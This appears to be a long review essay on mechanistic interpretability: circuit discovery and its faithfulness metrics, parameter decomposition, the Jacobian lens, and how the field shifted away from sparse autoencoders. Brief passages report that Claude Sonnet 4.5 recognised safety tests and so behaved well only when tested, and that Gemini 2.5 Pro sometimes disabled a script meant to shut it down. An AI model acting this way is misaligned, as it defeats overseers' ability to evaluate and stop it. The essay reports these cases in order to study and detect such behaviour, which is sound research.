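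In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step, since a model that had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to name California's capital.

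Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples a biased sample, because these are the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They treat each graph as a hypothesis, because the transcoder may produce the model's output by a different mechanism.

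Other limits come from how Ameisen and colleagues build the graphs. Because they fix the attention patterns, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why it attended to a particular token. They also add error nodes, which contain whatever the features fail to explain, and the outputs match the original model's exactly only because of these nodes. Without them, their best transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of prompts that excluded easy ones.

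The paper compares features to cells, but warns that cells are well defined while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Biologists took decades after Schwann to agree on what a cell was, so features may resemble cells more closely than the paper implies.

In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source version of its circuit-finding tool for models with public weights (Anthropic, 2025). Anyone can make a graph on the Neuronpedia website.

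### One prompt or a whole behaviour

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, so a small graph is not evidence that the whole behaviour is localised. Suppose a model uses five features to name each country's capital and never uses the same feature for two countries. Each graph would contain only five features, but naming 200 capitals would take 1,000. To show that a small circuit produces the whole behaviour, researchers would have to find much the same graph for many prompts.

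The indirect-object circuit is meant to explain how a model handles a whole type of sentence, but it may be an average over several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this by dividing tasks into variants and finding a circuit for each. The circuit for one variant carried over to the other in fewer than half of 136 pairs, drawn from four tasks and three models. The indirect-object task was among those where circuits often failed to carry over.

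### Whether a location predicts where edits work

If a fact is stored in one place in a model, that should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, using 652 facts that the model could complete correctly. The experiment examined whole layers rather than circuits, but it tested the same assumption that information is localised.

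They located each fact by *causal tracing*, which is patching by restoration. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability comes back:

tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and the layers restored) − p(Seattle, with noise)

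Next, Hase and colleagues used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP, to make the model state something false instead. ROME's inventors had chosen layer 6 because tracing placed facts in that region on average. If location mattered, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for facts that tracing placed there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

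Part of the reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. An edit may also override a fact stored elsewhere in the model, so these results don't rule out that GPT-J keeps facts in particular places. But tracing clearly didn't help in choosing a layer to edit.

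The experiment also exposed a weakness in earlier work. Researchers had often edited a suspected location and taken the change in behaviour as confirmation. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether an edit somewhere else would have worked just as well, and in GPT-J an edit elsewhere usually did.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate the rest of the model. The 87% for the indirect-object circuit is one such score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that go into a faithfulness score, including whether to ablate nodes or edges and what to replace them with. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

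The faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100% as these choices varied. A negative value means the circuit scores the wrong name above the right one, and a value above 100% means it favours the right name by a wider margin than the whole model does. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit had a median well above 100%.

The circuit's score even depended on whether researchers averaged across prompts before or after comparing the circuit with the full model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%, although it is too low on the first prompt and too high on the second. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the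 real circuit's scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt.

They then worked out what the scores mean by testing models whose workings were already known. These models came from Tracr, a program that turns written code into a small transformer. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". It has an edge that carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. If researchers replace that edge's activation with one from another input, nothing changes, so the edge seems unnecessary. If they replace it with zeros, the model loses the positions and fails.

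Both answers are correct, because they answer different questions. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a circuit requires specifying the ablation as well as the set of prompts. When they matched the "true" circuit to the ablation, ACDC and two other automatic methods found it perfectly. The tools worked when the question was clear, so I read this as a criticism of how researchers report circuits more than of the tools.

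### Comparing circuits with random ones

A faithfulness score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned circuit locality into statistical tests that a circuit could fail. The three strictest ask:

- **Equivalence:** Are the circuit and the full model equally likely to outperform each other on a random example?
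- **Independence:** Once the circuit is gone, is the performance of what remains unrelated to the full model's?
- **Minimality:** Does every edge matter more than an edge on a randomly added path?

They applied these three tests to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr models and passed all three, as they should. Two more came from small models. The one for continuing repeated text passed the tests for independence and minimality, and the one for completing computer documentation passed only minimality. The last two, from GPT-2 small, included the indirect-object circuit, and neither passed any test. About 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges could be removed with little effect, as could about half of the edges in the other circuit, which handles "greater than" comparisons between years.

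The easier tests, which compared each circuit with random ones, gave much more support to the idea that behaviour is localised. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. A random circuit should do as well as the real circuit only when it happens to contain that circuit, and the results roughly fitted this pattern.

These results suggest that Wang and colleagues found edges that matter greatly for the task, but not a module that contains all of it. Failing the independence test is to be expected in a model with backup heads.

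### Several circuits for one behaviour

None of this shows that a circuit is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of them computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this, such as:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

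Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. For each circuit, there were on average 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fitted the neurons' activity. That makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with each other. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

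A defender of circuits can reply that a network with such an easy task has plenty of spare capacity. Some evidence supports this. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks. But larger networks had far more explanations, and a language model is both larger and handles more tasks. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a language model.

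Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2. They trained on-off switches to find a circuit that could do the indirect-object task with everything else set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both got every sentence right but shared only 96 edges. Chen and colleagues also found similar pairs for other standard tasks.

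They describe this overlap as close to chance and say that repeated searches don't converge on a common core, but their own numbers are less clear-cut. The graph has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes should share about 46, half as many as they actually share. In 20 searches without the penalty, the same 20 edges turned up every time. If the searches had picked edges at random, we would expect practically none to do so. Any working circuit has to connect the input to the output, which makes some edges likelier than others, but probably not by enough to explain this.

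Chen and colleagues followed up these shared edges and found that just three of them, the same three as in the removal experiment above, were enough to select the right name 86.7% of the time. When they banned all three, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task. It did find good ones when they split the sentences by whether the answer was the first or second name, and they conclude that the three edges aren't essential. But splitting the sentences makes the task much easier, because if the answer always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name without identifying which name is repeated.

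A circuit can work in isolation without doing what the full model does, and the three-edge circuit seems to be an example. Its only attention head appears to be one that Wang and colleagues had found *lowers* the score of the names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score more, and the circuit would correctly choose Mary by a method that hardly resembles the full model's.

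Chen and colleagues also found that circuits were more stable when they had to meet a stricter target. With one method, the least similar pair of indirect-object circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to rank the two names correctly, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the variation between circuits therefore comes from setting too easy a target.

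Other work questions whether circuits are separable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs stay much the same across examples of a task, but the circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, and removing one task's circuit damages other tasks as much as that task. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task, but few of the same neurons recur from one set of examples to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this sort of instability with a method that offers guarantees about how much a circuit can change when the examples change.

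### What "no small circuit" would look like

Suppose 1,000 edges each contribute 0.1% of a behaviour, and ACDC deletes any edge whose removal reduces the behaviour by less than 0.5%. It will delete all of them, one after another, because each reduction is below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05% it will keep all of them, so no threshold gives a circuit that is both small and faithful.

These tools can therefore show that a behaviour has no small circuit, but only if researchers measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes. A researcher who uses a single threshold will always find a circuit, whether or not the behaviour is localised. Across many sizes, a localised behaviour should reach high faithfulness with a few edges, while a spread-out one should improve slowly as edges are added.

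The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark already collects this information. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) set up standard tests of circuit-finding methods on four tasks and five models, and found that gradient-based estimates and trained switches did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, describes the score as the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The benchmark uses this score to rank methods, so one will come first even on a task that has no small circuit. Comparing the curve with one for random circuits would also give some evidence of whether the task has a small circuit.

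Even a slowly rising curve wouldn't prove that a behaviour is spread out, because the search might have missed a small circuit. Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit only because their networks had a handful of neurons. In a large model, researchers would need to know how often a method misses circuits, and how often it reports one when a behaviour is spread out. Tracr models help measure how often a method misses circuits. To measure false reports, somebody would have to build models in which a behaviour is deliberately spread over thousands of edges.

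Redundancy is a separate possibility, and alignment researchers may have more reason to worry about it. A model can have several small circuits that each produce the same behaviour, in which case the tools will find one and give it a good score. Disabling that circuit may not stop the behaviour, just as disabling the name movers did not stop it in GPT-2.

Attribution graphs are worse at showing that a mechanism is absent. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a planned rhyme that were active before the line began. They say that in the other half the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have been planning; the graph would look the same in either case.

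## What interpretability researchers did after the disappointments of 2025

After the bad SAE results of early 2025, several prominent groups changed course within the year, even though the libraries, tutorials and trained newcomers were all still there. If SAEs had locked researchers in the way the winning tool does in Arthur's model, these groups would have kept using them, so lock-in to the program can't have been very strong. But a field can drop a program and keep its research frame, so it matters what these groups took up instead.

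### Sharkey's two waves

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) used Kuhn's phases of science to argue that mechanistic interpretability had entered a crisis. Sharkey wrote as an insider who had worked on SAEs since 2022.

*Zoom In* had compared interpretability to a field without a paradigm. Sharkey thinks it always had one, taken from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of brain-like networks. These fields supplied the ideas that networks represent things, that one representation can be spread across many neurons, and that representations can lie on top of one another and add up. The methods have the same origins. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel were already looking for the images that excite a single neuron. Patching resembles cooling a piece of brain to see what stops working, and the mathematics behind SAEs comes from work on vision in the 1990s.

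In Sharkey's account, the first wave lasted from about 2012 to 2021, when it was enough to show that a network contained any interpretable structure. It ran into trouble over neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists had known about since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with superposition and then SAEs, and by mid-2025 it had its own anomalies. Sharkey thought Google DeepMind's negative results had been the last straw.

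He calls the post "vague and handwavy", his evidence for a crisis is largely a feeling he had developed in recent months, and his team had a replacement to offer. The specific anomalies are therefore more useful than the label "crisis". The table lists them beside the answers he expected from the replacement, which splits a network's weights into parts called *mechanisms*.

| Anomaly in work with SAEs | Sharkey's proposed answer |
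|---|---|
| Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature | A feature is a property of the input that activates a mechanism |
| Some features, like the circle of weekdays, need several dimensions, and it is unclear where they begin and end | Mechanisms can have several dimensions too |
| Features have an unexplained geometry | They lie where later mechanisms need them |
| Small dictionaries miss features, and large ones split them | The parts must add up to the original weights, which limits both |
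| Representations can span several layers or attention heads | So can a mechanism |
| SAEs give mixed results on practical tasks | None |

The practical results, which had done most to bring on the crisis, are the one item for which he offered no theoretical answer.

Sharkey regrets that interpretability inherited ideas from neuroscience, which he says hasn't made a huge amount of progress because brains are so hard to experiment on. Adam Shai, a researcher who replied under the post, suspects that the framework itself is wrong. He reasons that artificial networks are easy to experiment on, so if the same ideas have led to little progress there too, the difficulty of experiments can't be the whole explanation. Shai calls this weak evidence against the framework, which seems right, since people had been studying large language models this way for only a few years.

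### Splitting up the weights

The replacement is *parameter decomposition*. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version in January 2025, and a more scalable one followed that June. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three conditions that the parts should meet:

- **Faithfulness:** They add up to the network's original weights.
- **Minimality:** The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
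- **Simplicity:** Each uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

A layer's weights form a matrix W, which turns an incoming activation x into an outgoing one. The later versions write W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + u3v3ᵀ + …

Each piece takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, using the weights in v, and outputs u multiplied by that sum.

Suppose a layer simply doubles both numbers in an activation, so that (3, 0) becomes (6, 0). Here are two ways to split its weights:

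| Split | Piece reads along | Piece writes along | Output for (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| A | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |

Both splits add up to the same weights and give the right answer, so which one training favors depends on the activations the layer receives. If it only ever receives activations like (3, 0) and (0, 3), split A needs one piece at a time and split B needs two, so training will favor A. If it receives activations like (3, 3) and (3, −3), training will favor B.

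Requiring the pieces to sum to the original weights is also a weaker safeguard than Sharkey had hoped. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to cheat. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a piece that reproduces the network's output on that text and claim that no other text needs it. They could then add one leftover piece, which they claim no text needs, to make the sum match the original weights. Each text would need only one piece, but together the pieces would be just a lookup table.

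Bushnaq, Sharkey and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. A second network predicts which pieces each text needs. An automatic adversary switches off the other pieces, fully or partly, in whatever combination does the most damage, and training penalizes that damage. The made-up pieces would fail this test because they interfere with one another when several are on. The test also catches two parts that cancel each other out, which a researcher would miss by removing everything outside a circuit at once.

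They tried this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and each token needed an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%. Some of the pieces in attention layers spanned several heads, as Sharkey had predicted. The pieces also split less than the features of transcoders, the relatives of SAEs that Anthropic uses for its circuit graphs.

The explanation is still quite lossy. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The explanation also fails if the adversary searches for long enough. After 20 steps of search, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 320 steps by 40.2. So pieces the method labels as unneeded can matter a great deal in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can make the explanation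 much more resistant to such searches, though they don't aim for perfect resistance, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts that do nothing useful.

When the team trained each method in its usual way, parameter decomposition achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of parts than transcoders did. It no longer had a clear lead when the training goals matched, though it still did better than transcoders on a goal it hadn't been trained for.

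Bushnaq and colleagues also used one piece to edit the model by hand, to make it complete emoticons with an "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, even though emoticons were a favourable case for the new method. They had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them. They suggest that hand edits may still help when labelled examples are scarce.

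### Is it the old approach with new objects?

Shai doubted that parameter decomposition, which breaks weights into parts, was fundamentally different from earlier work that broke activations into parts. He replaced "Parameter Decomposition" with "Activation Decomposition" in a passage where Sharkey explained the method's assumptions, and found that the passage still read quite well. Sharkey answered that he had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, that it keeps most second-wave ideas, and that it should still make words like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

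An SAE or transcoder is a separate network, usually much wider than the layer it describes, so it can compute things the original could not. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by splitting the original weights into pieces, since any combination of those pieces is still a setting of the same network. They reasonably say that their method therefore makes fewer assumptions about what a network represents.

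But each piece still reads and writes along a direction. Several pieces can be grouped into a larger mechanism with more dimensions, though the team rarely needed groups to interpret what it found. The method also assumes a version of circuit locality, that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any input, because otherwise nobody could divide the network into parts.

Later work has brought the two approaches closer together. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) tied each piece of a weight matrix to one feature in the activations. It also showed that a transcoder is already a kind of parameter decomposition under the paper's definition, which puts Shai's point in mathematical form.

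They also tested Bushnaq and colleagues' method on larger models. They gave a language model five texts, four that activated one piece and one that belonged to another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
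| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 37% | 20% | 22% |

This result looks bad for the purer form of parameter decomposition, but the comparison was run by a rival team and covered only one weight matrix in each model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all of their model's matrices together.

Cao and colleagues also removed pieces and measured whether this affected only the intended features. On Qwen, their method was 6.7 times as precise as removing random pieces, while Bushnaq and colleagues' method did no better than random. But Cao and colleagues identified the features by training a separate SAE, the kind of tool these methods are meant to replace. If SAE latents aren't the network's real units, the test favours methods that divide a network the way SAEs do.

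### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI, and check its progress on *proxy tasks*. A proxy task is something researchers can measure on today's models that should also help them understand the problem they care about.

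*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* bases its case for proxy tasks partly on the team's year of SAE research. In 2024 the team mostly tried to improve reconstruction for a given sparsity. The error fell, but nobody could say how much that mattered, and six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* the team had learned little about whether SAEs would give an interpretable account of any activation. It learned more from practical tests, such as its probing experiment on harmful requests. It still considered SAEs a powerful way to discover unexpected things, but not useful enough to justify the field's investment in them.

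Nanda's team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing safety tests had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than the simple vector. The 8% would be misleading if the vector also contained something related to bad behaviour. The team mentions this possibility but doesn't think it happened here.

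In another case, the team didn't need tools for examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. They recommend trying simple methods like this before more elaborate ones. They also warn that GPT-2 small, the model on which most circuit tools were tried, is so different from current models that its quirks may not generalize.

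The team dropped its commitment to one tool and to complete explanations. It still uses directions in activation space, and the success it cites most is a steering vector. But it uses directions because they work on a task and doesn't claim that networks are made of them, which makes its position easier to defend.

Some researchers thought the change went too far. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda's team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. It wants some researchers to continue that work, but thinks too many already prefer it.

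*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that interpretability takes more resources than methods that ignore a model's insides. If both are judged on the same tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a real risk when the task is badly chosen, but less so when the task itself measures understanding. For example, one team gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers had to find it.

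Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the original aim of fully understanding models. He thinks full understanding makes it much easier to tell what is really going on, and he cites progress on finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Some of this progress comes from training models with sparse weights to make their circuits easier to interpret. These models show that small circuits are possible, but they are poor evidence that ordinary models have them, because researchers designed these models to be sparse.

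### The case against the whole program

In May 2025, before Nanda's announcement, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the whole mechanistic program rests on a mistake. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following single molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and if someone could explain its behaviour in a paragraph, the model probably wouldn't need to be so large. A shorter explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

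They also point to the field's record. Researchers once hoped that *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, would explain its decisions. By 2020 others had found that replacing layers of the network with random values barely changed some of these maps. In 2023 a team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

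Interpretability researchers already knew from the saliency result that a method could produce convincing explanations of a random network, yet no one published a large-scale test of SAEs on random networks until January 2025.

The argument about length is strong against anyone who expects to hold a whole model in mind, but weaker against someone who wants to look up one part at a time, as doctors do with the body. The record also includes methods that don't study mechanisms. Saliency maps, for example, show which pixels mattered but not how the model used them, so their failure is little evidence about whether circuits exist.

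*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that interpretability has already led to better systems. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for looking inside image classifiers to build a record-breaking one, and later work on *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns, helped people design new kinds of language model. These examples counter the claim that the research has been useless, but they don't address the worry about rare and dangerous cases, because a partial explanation that helps a designer is often no help to a safety auditor.

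Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, partly accept the criticism but blame the field's standards more than its methods. They want researchers to judge an insight by whether it enables concrete decisions outside interpretability. Their view is close to Nanda's.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject circuits and SAEs entirely. They recommend *representation engineering*, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour. In practice this usually means finding directions in the model's activations and adding them, so their basic tool is much the same as that of the researchers they criticize.

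### Reading activations as words

Some newer tools produce sentences instead of lists of latents. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both Nanda and Gao and proposes training specialized AI assistants to interpret other models. In a related group of tools, called NLAs, a model describes an activation in ordinary language.

The descriptions these tools produce no longer rely on the assumption that each concept has its own direction, since a sentence can describe something that no single latent matches. The tools still assume that the important contents of an activation can be put into words. They also add a new source of error. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, users can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the describing model may invent thoughts that aren't there. These inventions are harder to spot than a meaningless latent because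 they are written fluently.

Anthropic took another route in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers calculate how a slight change to an activation affects the model's final layer, then average the result over positions in 1,000 texts, which gives each token its own direction.

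Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Raising the first number by 1 adds 2 to the score for "soccer" in one text and 4 in another. Raising the second number by 1 adds 1 to the score in one text and subtracts 1 in the other. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens direction for "soccer" is (3, 0), and an activation of (2, 5) scores 6. Because of the averaging, the direction reflects a change's general effect rather than its effect in one text.

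The score is a weighted sum, as with a linear probe, but the labels come from the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to label examples. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high in the lens just before it appeared in the model's output. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one, the output changed to "Rugby".

They then split each concept vector in a set into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it for the matching part of a new concept's vector brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The method itself produces part of this difference, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words.

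In a more surprising test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at successive layers, although neither word was in the output. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared in the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues drop the learned dictionary and any claim to a complete list of concepts. The words in the lens account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and Anthropic says that fluent speech and simple recall continue without them. A concept with no single-token name may not show up. But they still treat an activation as a sum of a few active directions, usually no more than 25 for the part the lens words account for, and they change behaviour by adding or swapping directions.

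Neuroscience also still supplies the broader framework. The paper takes its title and its list of tests from global workspace theory, which says that the brain makes information conscious by sharing it widely among specialized processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, say in their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, that Anthropic's report was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions. Their questions may well have improved the experiments, but as developers of the theory, they are not the most independent judges of where it applies.

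### Leaving the tool and keeping the directions

Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and only seven months after releasing Gemma Scope. By comparison, candidate-gene studies of depression were still popular seven years after the first large analysis contradicted their findings.

Researchers mostly narrowed their use of SAEs rather than abandoning them. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as Nanda's announcement. Peng and colleagues defended SAEs in 2026 as a way to discover unknown concepts, and Cao and colleagues used one for measurement.

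Some researchers probably changed tools to follow fashion. Nanda's team advises researchers to look for less explored subjects, and says it is much easier to make an impact by studying models that reason at length than by studying SAEs. Anyone who follows that advice will leave a crowded tool even if it works. Bushnaq and colleagues won people over with a method they tested mainly on reconstruction, interpretability and editing. They did not do it by beating linear probes at recognizing harmful requests, the sort of task that had counted against SAEs.

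Google DeepMind's decision is better evidence of a real exit from SAEs. The team had invested heavily in them, so it had reasons to stay. It made a testable prediction, reported that the prediction had failed, and still recommended SAEs for the job they did well, which a team only following fashion would have had little reason to do.

The assumption of directions did not leave with the tool.

| Approach | What directions still do |
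|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | Each piece of the weights reads along one and writes along another |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Steering vectors and linear probes are among the first methods to try |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find them for chosen concepts and add or remove them |
| Jacobian lens | Each token has one |
| Descriptions in ordinary language | Nothing, in what the user sees |

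The clearest move away from straight directions in 2026 was steering along curves. It came from people who had seen straight-line steering go wrong, and had little to do with the disappointment with SAEs.

Researchers may have kept using directions because models often do represent concepts that way. Subtracting one direction changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour on safety tests, and swapping two changed its answer from soccer to rugby. But directions are also much easier to keep than to replace. A researcher who switches from SAEs to linear probes can use the same activations, the same tests and much of the same software. Replacing directions would require new ways to find concepts in a model, change them and check whether either step had worked.

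## Which evidence separates discovery from entrenchment

People usually defend a popular tool or assumption by pointing to its many users, its papers and a few striking results. All of these would probably look much the same whether the tool or assumption was right or people kept it only because that was easy.

*Discovery* here means that a tool's results mainly reflect the thing under study. *Entrenchment* means that the tool would have produced similar results, and kept its users, even if its built-in assumption were false. One tool can involve both, so it helps to ask about one claim at a time. Schwann, for example, was right that animals consist of cells but wrong about how cells form.

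### Why popularity settles so little

A *likelihood ratio* measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two explanations. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Under Bayes's rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the starting odds multiplied by this ratio. The numbers below are invented, for someone who starts out thinking discovery and entrenchment are equally likely.

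| Evidence | Probability if discovery | Probability if entrenchment | Likelihood ratio | New probability of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| The tool passes a null baseline | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| The tool fails a null baseline | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 20% |
| The tool passes two independent tests of this kind | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 94% |

Adoption is very likely whether a tool leads to discovery or entrenchment, so it barely helps distinguish them. It might be slightly more likely if the tool works, since some disappointed users leave. But even probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. We also can't multiply that ratio again for each new paper, because researchers write papers partly in response to one another, so the papers aren't independent evidence.

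The null baseline is useful because a tool with a false assumption has only a 0.2 chance of passing. If that chance were 0.7, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, making it no better as evidence than a popularity count. Researchers can make the test harder to pass by allowing the same freedom in analyzing the random version as the real one, and by searching just as hard for good examples.

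### Tests that can go either way

| Test | Favours discovery | Favours entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | The real tool clearly beats a version with random parts | The random version does about as well |
| Agreement between tools with different assumptions | They match in specific details | They match only in general terms, or only when they share an assumption |
| Planted truth | The tool finds what the experimenters put in, and reports little where they put nothing | It misses what they put in, or reports just as much where they put nothing |
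| Comparison with methods that do without the tool | It adds something to a well-tuned simpler method | Its advantage disappears once somebody improves the simpler method |
| Surprising finding | Somebody confirms it by another route | Nobody can see it without the tool |
| Reporting failure | The tool sometimes returns a clear "no" | It returns its usual type of result whatever it examines |
| Testing compared with use | Researchers test the assumption where they rely on it | They cite tests from other settings |
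| Reaction to failure | Users narrow the claim or make a new, risky prediction | Users explain away each failure and carry on |

A null baseline can also be evidence against the score rather than the tool, as it was when sparse autoencoders with random parts scored nearly as well as trained ones.

Hacking argued that if two unrelated microscopes show the same dots, the dots are unlikely to be artifacts of the instruments. This reasoning works only for tools that differ in the assumption being tested. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all work with directions in a model's activation space. If all three identify the same direction for honesty, that direction is probably useful, but the agreement is little evidence that directions are the basic units of the model's representations.

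Comparisons with simpler methods measure how useful a tool is, not whether its findings are true. An SAE can do worse than a linear probe at recognizing harmful requests and still have found real features. These comparisons matter most when people have justified a tool by its usefulness.

Many tools give no sign when they fail. An SAE returns a dictionary for any activations, whereas cancer researchers who moved tumour DNA into healthy cells might have seen nothing happen. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to make failure possible by definition. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is falsifiable, and they call it faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's, not just its final answer. They also say that the field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory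 Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks generalize. A failed explanation is only weak evidence against this conjecture, because the next attempt might succeed. Researchers could test it more strictly by saying in advance how much of a particular model they expect to explain, and by when.

Evidence about a tool's users is weaker than evidence about the tool itself. The survey's count of 38 works that assume linear representation and 20 that test it is evidence about users, and so is Google DeepMind's move away from SAEs.

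### Claims that go further than the evidence

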